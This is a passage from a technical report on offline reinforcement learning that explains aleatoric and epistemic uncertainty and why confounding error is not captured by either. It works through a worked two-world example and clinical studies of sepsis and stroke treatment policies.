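# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in offline learning, and why confounding error escapes both

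## What can go wrong when a learner has only a fixed record of past decisions?

Offline learning, short for offline reinforcement learning and called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers, is the branch of machine learning in which a program derives a rule for making decisions from a fixed dataset of decisions that somebody else made. The program cannot try an action and see what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which suits games well but hospitals very poorly. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out letting a half-trained program treat patients, and suggest that old treatment histories may be the only way to train one. A simulator would be another way, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that accurate simulators of human biology and psychology are hard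 to build.

Sometimes a treatment rule has to be learned from patient records alone, as in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Septic shock is a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it first with the drug norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody is sure when to add it. The team derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then checked it against the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals, without ever using it to decide how anyone was treated.

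### From one decision to many

The simplest case is a single decision per patient. The *state* s is what the record holds about the patient when the decision is made, the *action* a is the treatment, and the *reward* r is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy*, π_b, is the usually unwritten rule by which the doctors chose the recorded actions. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn if used. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, or a contextual bandit when the decision-maker sees a state before choosing.

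Most treatment is a sequence of decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each hospital stay into up to 120 one-hour steps, and the action at each step was whether to start vasopressin. Their reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ at 0.99 per hour, so a reward five days away counts for about 30% of an immediate one.

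The Markov assumption is that the patient's future depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. How well it holds depends on which variables the state includes. In *ABC'S of AI*, a critique by clinicians of the vasopressin study, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) object that the study's 14 hourly measurements leave out recent trends and earlier treatment decisions, so patients who need different care can have the same state in the model.

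In a sequence, the value of an action includes everything that follows from it. Write Q^π(s, a) for the total discounted reward that a patient in state s can expect after action a, if policy π makes all later decisions. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right], \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

In words, the value of acting now is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up an hour later, averaged over what might happen. This relation makes long records usable, because every recorded hour supplies a state, an action, a reward and a next state. A learner can start from an arbitrary guess at Q, compute the right-hand side for each recorded hour, fit a new Q to the results by regression, and repeat. Jiang and Xie treat this procedure, fitted Q-evaluation, as the prototype of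 many popular methods. Its drawback is that an error in the value of a later state passes back, discounted, into every earlier state that leads there.

### Judging a rule that nobody followed

A learned policy is useful only if it differs from what the doctors did, which is why Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. The difference can be large. In the external records, the doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the vasopressin rule would have given it to 87%. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and the doctors started it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended. So the evidence about the new policy has to come from the patients who happened to get the treatment it recommends.

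One way to use those patients is to reweight the records. Say the doctors gave the drug to one in five patients of a certain kind, and the new rule gives it to all of them. Each treated record then counts five times and each untreated record not at all. In general a record's weight is the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the behaviour policy, and for a single decision the estimated value is

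$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i .$$

This is called importance sampling. It gives the right answer on average if the behaviour policy sometimes took every action the new policy would take (the *coverage* condition) and the probabilities in the denominator are the doctors' actual probabilities of choosing each action.

The weight for a sequence is the product of the ratios at every step, which can quickly become extreme. If doctors had made ten hourly yes-or-no decisions by tossing a coin, a fixed rule would agree with about one record in 1,024, and that record would carry a weight of 1,024. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a sepsis policy and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 test patients,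 but only about 25 on average had nonzero weight. Those patients also had unusually short stays of under four four-hour intervals, compared with a typical 13. In stroke care, Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found that reweighting left an effective sample size of 0.21% in data where the most common of six treatments was about 35 times as frequent as the rarest.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long product, but no method can supply outcomes for treatments nobody gave. Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a poor estimated value. The record included hardly any untreated patients who were as sick, so it couldn't show that the alternative was worse.

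### Three sources of error

Some of what goes wrong is due to chance. Two patients with identical records can get the same drug, and one survives while the other dies. This variation in outcomes, given everything observed, is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) describes it as intrinsic to the process, so that even infinite data would not reduce it. With more data, a learner can estimate the odds of survival more precisely, but it still can't predict which of the two patients will live.

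*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. If only four patients with a rare combination of illnesses ever received the drug, and all four lived, the drug may be excellent or the patients may have been lucky. Data on four hundred more such patients would make it much clearer which. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses "epistemic" only for uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove, though some writers use it for any kind of ignorance.

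The remaining error comes from the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient's skin is mottled, a sign of severe illness, and starts a strong drug early but doesn't record the observation. Patients with mottled skin die more often whatever treatment they get, so among patients with the same recorded state, those given the strong drug die more often. The true severity of the illness is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its outcome. *Confounding error* is the resulting gap between the outcome seen when doctors chose an action and the outcome that would follow if someone imposed it.

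The distortion can also make a treatment look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention, as one reason early vasopressin might help, that it may reflect closer monitoring by attentive staff. But if attentive staff both start the drug early and save more patients by other means, part of the apparent benefit comes from those other means, and a rule that prescribes early vasopressin will not reproduce that part on a less attentive ward. The study's records also lacked the source of infection and how long it took to control. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have affected their results, and calculate that an unrecorded factor would have to raise both adherence to the rule and mortality by more than 45% to explain the results away fully. Murray and colleagues, who note that antibiotics and culture results were also missing, read the same calculation as a sign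 that fairly small unobserved differences could matter.

Whether the factor was recorded matters a great deal. In Rhee's study of 44,894 stroke patients, severity was recorded but still distorted the evaluation, because the reward was the patient's later disability, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. The learned policy seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0101 on a scale where one point of disability is worth 0.167. The effect was small, but its p-value was 0.0002. Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from baseline data and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, and Rhee presents it as a stress test rather than a causal estimate. Even this test would have been impossible if the registry had not recorded severity.

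### Seeing an action and imposing it

The phrase "the average outcome of patients who get treatment a" can mean two different quantities. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, first presented in 1995, illustrate the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so. Formally, the action do(X = x) replaces the mechanism that normally sets X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

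The hospital's records contain the first quantity, E[r | s, a], the average reward in state s when the doctors chose a. Evaluating a new policy requires the second, E[r | s, do(a)], because the policy will set the treatment itself, without information about the mottled skin. The expected reward when the learner sets the action, or follows a new policy throughout, is an *interventional value*. The recorded states, actions and rewards come from the *observational distribution*. Experiments measure interventional values directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in which some hospitals aim to add vasopressin once other blood-pressure drugs reach a fairly low dose (0.1 μg/kg/min, in norepinephrine equivalents) and others wait for a dose four times as high. Doctors may still depart from the strategy for an individual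 patient, but how ill a patient looks does not affect which strategy the hospital is assigned.

Without an experiment, a learner can find the interventional value only if it is *identifiable*, meaning that the observational distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Galles and Pearl define an effect as identifiable if any two causal models that give the same distribution over the observed variables (with some probability on every combination of their values) also give the same effect. A large enough sample will reveal an identifiable effect. An effect can be identifiable even when a relevant variable is unrecorded. If nobody noted the season but somebody noted the rain, we can still recover the effect of the sprinkler on the pavement by comparing sprinkler on and off within rainy days and within dry days, then averaging the two comparisons according to how often it rains.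 A hospital can do the same with severity if the chart records it.

If a confounder is not recorded, the learner may be unable to adjust for it by averaging over its values. A strong drug might kill patients, or it might be harmless but given by doctors to patients who were already dying. Both explanations can produce exactly the same table of states, treatments and deaths. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check on the data can establish that it includes every confounder, so people who know the disease and the ward have to make that judgement.

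Standard methods do not solve this problem. Reweighting requires the probability that the doctor would choose the treatment, and a probability computed from the recorded state is wrong when the doctor was also responding to something unrecorded. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard methods for evaluating one policy on data from another are biased under hidden confounding, because they cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the influence of the confounder. Learning a model of the patient and planning with it has the same problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls the conventional way of fitting such models "fundamentally inconsistent", since the fitted transitions and rewards describe what happened under the doctors' choices, not what would happen under a new policy.

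### Which errors does an uncertainty estimate register?

Offline methods commonly guard against mistakes by estimating how uncertain each action's value is and avoiding actions whose values are too uncertain. This protects only against errors that raise the uncertainty estimate. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the advantage of their rule at 31 reward units, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52 obtained by resampling the data. Resampling captures the variation expected from a limited sample, so the interval would not necessarily have been wider if the unrecorded source of infection had distorted the whole comparison.

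In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) claim that methods for quantifying aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning cannot capture confounding error at all. They attribute statistical error to randomness in the environment and to finite data. They distinguish it from structural biases, which do not depend on the amount of data and include confounding, gaps in coverage, and a class of models too simple for the problem.

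## How are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measured?

Statisticians long treated uncertainty as nearly the same thing as probability, according to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), which surveys attempts to divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The most common approach starts with a collection of models that all fit the records reasonably well. Each model predicts a spread of outcomes for a patient, and the average of these spreads is the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate is how much the models' predictions differ from each other.

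### Splitting the total

Take a treatment whose outcome y is survival (1) or death (0). Let x stand for the recorded state and action, and θ for the parameters of one model, the numbers that determine its predictions. If we pick a model at random from the collection and then draw an outcome from its prediction, the variance of that outcome splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

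The law of total variance splits the variance of outcomes into an aleatoric term and an epistemic term. The aleatoric term is the variance outcomes would have if one model were correct, averaged over all the models. If a model gives survival a probability p, the variance under that model is p(1 − p). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses this form. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean predictions across models.

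The other standard split uses entropy, which for two outcomes is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at even odds. The unit is the nat, which just means that the logarithms are natural ones. Writing p_θ for the probability from model θ and p̄ for the average over models,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

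Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the *mutual information* between outcome and model, which is how much knowing which model was correct would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. In practice, researchers calculate it by subtracting the aleatoric term from the total.

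In one collection of models, every model might give a patient a 0.5 chance of survival. In another, half the models might give the same patient a 0.1 chance and half a 0.9 chance.

| Models' predictions | Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| All 0.5 | Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
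| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | Variance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is the same. Collecting more records of the same kind is unlikely to help much if every model gives even odds. If the models are split, however, more records should show whether the treatment saves one patient in ten or nine in ten.

In the split case, the epistemic share of total uncertainty is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance, although the predictions are the same. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces such differences to how predictions are scored. Squared error leads to the variance decomposition and logarithmic loss to the entropy decomposition. The paper also expresses mutual information as the average divergence of each model's prediction from the averaged prediction, so mutual information is a kind of variance for probabilities.

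Some researchers question whether disagreement is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in chatbots, imagine a learner with only two models left, one that gives an event probability 0 and one that gives it probability 1. These models disagree as much as possible, so mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693. But if epistemic uncertainty means the number of models the learner has not ruled out, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. A learner who knows nothing, and regards every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a mutual information of only 0.193. Grünefeld and colleagues count this among the defects of mutual information and prefer the variance split, which they say avoids them. The variance split avoids some of those defects but still has this one, because the variance of the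 predictions is 0.25 for the learner with two models and 0.083 for the learner who knows nothing.

### What happens as the records accumulate

A simple average shows the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by an unknown average amount μ, and individual responses vary around μ with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, so the variance σ² is 100. The sum of n independent responses has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², leaving σ²/n.

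The Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It begins with a *prior*, a distribution over the values of μ that seem plausible before anyone sees the data, and updates it to a *posterior*. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for linear models, and for a simple average with prior variance λ it becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu \mid \text{data}) = \left(\frac{n}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{-1} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

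If the prior is vague, the epistemic variance is about 25 after four patients and 0.25 after four hundred. The aleatoric variance is 100 in both cases. The total variance for the next patient's response therefore falls from 125 to 100.25, and more records cannot bring it below 100. Halving the epistemic standard deviation takes four times as many patients, because it is the square root of the variance.

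Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are easy to confuse because both appear as the spread of a distribution. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has come up heads n times and tails n times. As n grows, a Bayesian's beliefs about the coin's bias narrow towards one half. Distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of rewards instead of the average, converges on a distribution with half the probability on heads and half on tails. That distribution stays wide however many times the coin is tossed, because it describes the coin's randomness rather than uncertainty about its bias.

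The aleatoric part also depends on what the record contains. If severely ill patients respond less to the drug and nobody recorded severity, the difference between severe and mild cases is part of the 100. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though people often call it irreducible. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), an influential source of the entropy split, models unrecorded influences by giving its networks an extra, unobserved random input, which can produce complicated patterns of noise. The resulting spread counts as aleatoric, and uncertainty about the network's weights counts as epistemic.

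### Where the collection of models comes from

For a simple average, the formula gives the posterior directly, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network, which may have millions of parameters. Ordinary training produces only one set of weights, so researchers need another way to generate a spread of models.

*Sampling from an approximate posterior* is the method closest to the Bayesian calculation. It starts with a prior over the weights and approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. Sets of weights are then drawn from this distribution, and each set defines one model.

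The *bootstrap* creates each new dataset by drawing n records at random, with replacement, from the original n, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. It then trains a model on each dataset. For a simple average, the variance across the bootstrap averages is about σ²/n, which is the correct value. But the bootstrap can fail badly with few records. For example, the four patients with a rare combination of illnesses all survived on the drug, so every resample contains only survivors and the bootstrap variance is zero. A Bayesian who initially considered all survival rates equally likely would now expect a rate of 83%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

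Osband and colleagues point out a weakness of the bootstrap, which is that its only source of uncertainty is the observed data. They propose adding to each network a second network whose random weights are never trained. Training adjusts the first network until the sum of the two fits the data. The models then tend to agree where there are many records and to differ elsewhere, because their random networks differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a version of this procedure, which also adds noise to the recorded outcomes, samples from the exact posterior.

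A *deep ensemble* is simpler. It consists of several copies of the same network, often five or ten, each trained on all the records from different random starting weights. Large networks have many settings that fit the data about equally well, and different starting weights lead to different settings. The spread in predictions therefore depends on the model having many good fits. Our simple average has only one, so every run would end at the same number and the ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty, regardless of whether there were four patients or four hundred.

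*Dropout* needs only one trained network. During training, the program randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. It usually stops doing this after training, but to estimate uncertainty it continues and runs the same patient's data through the network many times. In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, each pass produces a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the means is the epistemic estimate.

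*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, treats the dropout passes as approximate samples from a posterior, but adds that they do not cover the possible weights well enough to represent it. A likely reason, given in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), is that dropout only perturbs a single fitted network. Osband and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the spread of predictions unchanged, whereas a posterior that treated the copies as new patients would narrow. Later versions tune the dropout rate to the data, which helps, though Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how quickly this works.

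| Method | What differs between models | What the models share |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior | Weights drawn from a distribution | All the records, the prior, the network design |
| Bootstrap | The resampled records | The pool of records, the network design |
| Deep ensemble | Random starting weights | All the records, the network design |
| Dropout | Which units are off | All the records, one set of trained weights |

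In every row, the models all receive the same recorded variables, so if severity is missing from the chart, no model has it. They also estimate the same target, normally the outcome in a given state when the doctors chose a given action. Their records all come from the same source, hospitals where doctors made the choices. A bootstrap resample may repeat some patients and omit others, but it cannot add a patient whose treatment was chosen in a way not found in the original data.

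Sequences of decisions add a further difficulty, because uncertainty about a later state should carry back to the states before it. Suppose a patient always passes from state 1 to state 2, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The two states then have the same value, so any uncertainty about the second applies equally to the first. Osband and colleagues prove that a common training procedure loses this uncertainty. The procedure fits a distribution for the value of state 1 by minimising squared error against independent draws from the distribution for state 2, and the best fit has zero variance. An ensemble can avoid the problem if each network learns the value of state 1 from its own estimate for state 2, because differences between the networks' estimates for state 2 then carry back to state 1.

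### How well do the two estimates separate?

If the two estimates measured different things, an input could score high on one without scoring high on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied the entropy split to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles and dropout, and ranked the test images by each estimate. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

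Aleatoric and epistemic estimates should correlate to some extent. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network trains on fewer of them and should have higher uncertainty of both kinds about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found it was at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the formulas for splitting uncertainty. They also found a pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15 by taking each from a different method instead of splitting one total.

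Kirchhof and colleagues build on these results, which they give as correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, and conclude that no exact split is possible. Kirchhof is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent evidence. They point out that the aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, a task meant for the epistemic estimates. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the two are entangled, because a learner with little information about a patient also has little information about how random that patient's outcome is.

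*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the arithmetic of the entropy split prevents a small collection of models from producing every combination of the two estimates. If four models give survival a probability of 0 and a fifth gives 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.065 nats and the epistemic part is 0.033. Most of the total counts as aleatoric, even though this looks like a case of pure disagreement between models. No other set of five predictions with the same total would have a smaller aleatoric part. The restriction applies only where the aleatoric estimate is at most ln 2 divided by the number of models, or 0.139 nats for five, so it matters most for confident predictions and weakens as the collection grows.

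To see how much this matters for real networks, the team trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They left three of the ten classes out of training and tested whether the uncertainty estimates could identify images from those classes. The aleatoric estimate often did better than the epistemic one. The epistemic share of total uncertainty also fell as the networks grew, a pattern known as epistemic collapse, and was about 20% for the largest. Adding models to the ensemble raised this share, partly because small ensembles underestimate mutual information.

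Results are somewhat better for medical images. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods to outline structures in lung scans, head-and-neck MRI scans and photographs of the retina. Several doctors had outlined each image, so the team could check the aleatoric estimate against the doctors' disagreement. For most combinations and tasks, the estimate that should work better in theory did so. Ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best.

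All these studies judge the epistemic estimate by how well it does some other task, since nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a photograph. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the input variables from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. This let them compute the correct posterior and compare 17 methods against it on 312 tasks. The true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had a rank correlation of 0.42, close to the unavoidable part of the correlation in the ImageNet study. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for deep ensembles, slightly below that of the true values, and 0.50 for dropout, a little above it. One method, a form of boosted decision trees, had a correlation of 1.00, so its two estimates carried the same information.

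However, low entanglement did not make the estimates accurate. Across methods, rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates. Epistemic uncertainty was defined here to include the predictor's bias, which the estimates mostly missed. All the tasks involved predicting a number from a table of measurements, so the results do not rule out that the ImageNet correlations reflect a real problem.

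Two studies cast doubt on the usual test of epistemic estimates, which is whether they can pick out unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The two methods that had tracked true uncertainty best did this almost perfectly, scoring about 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the team compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the scores fell to 0.53 and 0.55. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. The best possible strategy for detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from the usual epistemic scores, so a method can fail the test and still measure epistemic uncertainty well.

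This supports those who defend the distinction but not its current measures. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors argued in 2026 that the two kinds of uncertainty are sound concepts and that the problem lies in the mathematical frameworks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more critical of the concepts, arguing that researchers want to describe more quantities than two labels can cover, but it also finds that the popular entropy measures can be poor estimators. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, for instance in deciding which data to collect next, if people define them precisely.

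The case of a simple average supports those who defend the distinction, because both kinds of uncertainty have an exact meaning and only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as patients are added. The two are difficult to separate in a neural network, which can distort offline learning. If the epistemic estimate rises whenever outcomes are noisy, a learner that avoids actions with high epistemic estimates will avoid treatments with erratic results, even when thousands of records show that they work well on average.

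## Why does confounding error remain with unlimited data?

Suppose a hospital has unlimited records of patients who received one of two treatments, A or B. Each record holds only the treatment and whether the patient recovered. More records of the same kind would add nothing, so no epistemic uncertainty remains in the narrow sense. A learner can still rank the treatments in the wrong order if the doctors chose treatments based on something they did not record.

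### The treatment example

Half the patients have a mild form of the illness and half have a severe form. The doctors can tell which form a patient has, but they do not record it. B works better for both groups, and the doctors give it mainly to severe cases.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery rate with A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate with B | 0.9 | 0.4 |
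| Share to whom doctors give A | 80% | 20% |

Out of every 100 patients, 40 mild and 10 severe cases get A. Of these, 32 mild and 3 severe cases recover, so the recorded recovery rate for A is 35 out of 50, or 0.70. The other 10 mild and 40 severe cases get B. Of these, 9 mild and 16 severe cases recover, so the recorded recovery rate for B is 25 out of 50, or 0.50.

If the hospital gave A to everyone, the recovery rate would be the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55. If it gave B to everyone, the rate would be 0.65. These are the interventional values. The recorded rate is 0.15 too high for A and 0.15 too low for B, which is enough to reverse their order. Under the doctors' mix of treatments, 60 patients in 100 recover. A learner that relies on the records would switch everyone to A, with a predicted 70 recoveries in 100, and 55 would recover.

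The error arises because the two treatments went to different mixtures of patients. Write z for the hidden severity. By Bayes' rule, the share of patients with severity z among those who got treatment a is

$$P(z \mid a) = \frac{\pi_b(a \mid z)}{\pi_b(a)}\,P(z).$$

Mild cases make up (0.8 / 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.8 of the records for treatment A. The recorded rate for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, while the interventional value gives each group a weight of 0.5. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, derives the general version of this formula. Dividing each record's weight by the ratio π_b(a | z) / π_b(a) would remove the error, but computing that ratio requires knowing z.

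The doctors are four times as likely to give A to a mild case as to a severe one. The *confounding strength* Γ is the largest such ratio, so here Γ = 4.

### A second world with the same records

In a different hypothetical hospital, all patients are equally ill and the doctors choose each patient's treatment by tossing a coin. A cures 70% of the patients who get it and B cures 50%. This hospital has no hidden confounder, and A really is the better treatment.

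| Share of all records | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| A, recovered | 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| A, not recovered | 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| B, recovered | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| B, not recovered | 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The first world's column sums over mild and severe cases. The four shares make up the whole observational distribution and are the same in both worlds. With a million records from either hospital, we could estimate the shares to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but we could not tell which hospital the records came from. Pace and colleagues illustrate confounding with a similar pair, in which one world has a single type of case and the other has two equally common types that the behaviour policy treats differently. The best action also differs between their two worlds.

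The second world takes the recorded frequencies at face value. We can construct such a world for any table of treatments and outcomes, so no one can show from the records alone that there is hidden confounding. Someone who had watched the doctors toss coins could rule out the first world, but only by knowing how the records came about, which the records don't include. An experiment would also help. If a hospital gave A to 100 patients chosen at random, checking whether the recovery rate was above or below 62.5% would identify the right world more than nine times out of ten.

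### Why no procedure can do better

The argument does not depend on how the learner works. Let a procedure be any rule that turns n records into an estimate v̂ of a policy's value, with or without random numbers of its own. Suppose two worlds give individual records the same distribution, and that the policy's true value is v₁ in the first and v₂ in the second. Datasets of n independent records then have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does v̂. Whatever number v̂ turns out to be,

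$$|\hat v - v_1| + |\hat v - v_2| \;\ge\; |v_1 - v_2|.$$

Averaging over datasets shows that the expected errors in the two worlds add up to at least |v₁ − v₂|, so the expected error in at least one world is at least half that difference. This bound does not depend on the number of records, n, so adding more records does not lower it.

The policy of always giving A has a value of 0.55 in the first world and 0.70 in the second, so every procedure for estimating it has an expected error of at least 0.075 in one of them. A procedure for choosing a treatment picks A with the same probability q in both worlds, so it is wrong with probability q in the first and 1 − q in the second. No procedure can therefore do better than a coin toss in both. Adding a prior doesn't let the data distinguish the worlds either, because a Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two will still have even odds after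 a billion records.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form. When a learner with only observational data answers questions about interventions, its worst-case error rate is at least half the largest disagreement between the models that fit the data. The models in that paper disagree because some combinations of inputs never occur in the data. The treatment example differs because both treatments are common, so the problem there is not a gap in coverage.

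According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true causal model there is a neural causal model that matches the observational data perfectly but behaves differently from the true model under intervention. Only assumptions from outside the data, such as which variables can influence which, can reduce the number of candidate models.

### Compatible worlds for sequences of decisions

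The same reasoning applies when each record is a *trajectory* τ, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards for one patient. Pace and colleagues assume that each patient has a hidden context z, drawn from a distribution ν and fixed throughout. The first state has distribution ρ₀, rewards have distribution P_r, and T gives the probabilities of the next state. The observational distribution of trajectories is then

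$$P_{\pi_b}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\left[\rho_0(s_0\mid z)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t,z)\,P_r(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\right].$$

A *compatible world* specifies the possible values of the hidden context, their distribution, and rules for first states, rewards, transitions and the doctors' choices. Together, these must give every trajectory its observed probability. The two hospitals above are compatible worlds for the same table. There are infinitely many others, since a small change in the share of mild cases can be offset by small changes in the other numbers.

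We find the value of a new policy π in a compatible world by replacing π_b with π and leaving everything else unchanged. The data determine only the average, over z, of the whole product inside the brackets. Replacing one factor produces a different average, which the data do not determine, so it can differ between compatible worlds.

Although the context z is fixed, Pace and colleagues point out that it can be a list containing a separate hidden value for every step, so the definition also covers confounders that change during treatment. The face-value recipe also works here, provided that the state includes the patient's entire recorded history. Treating the observed frequencies of each action, reward and next state after each history as the true mechanisms gives a compatible world without a confounder.

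### Hidden information that nobody acted on

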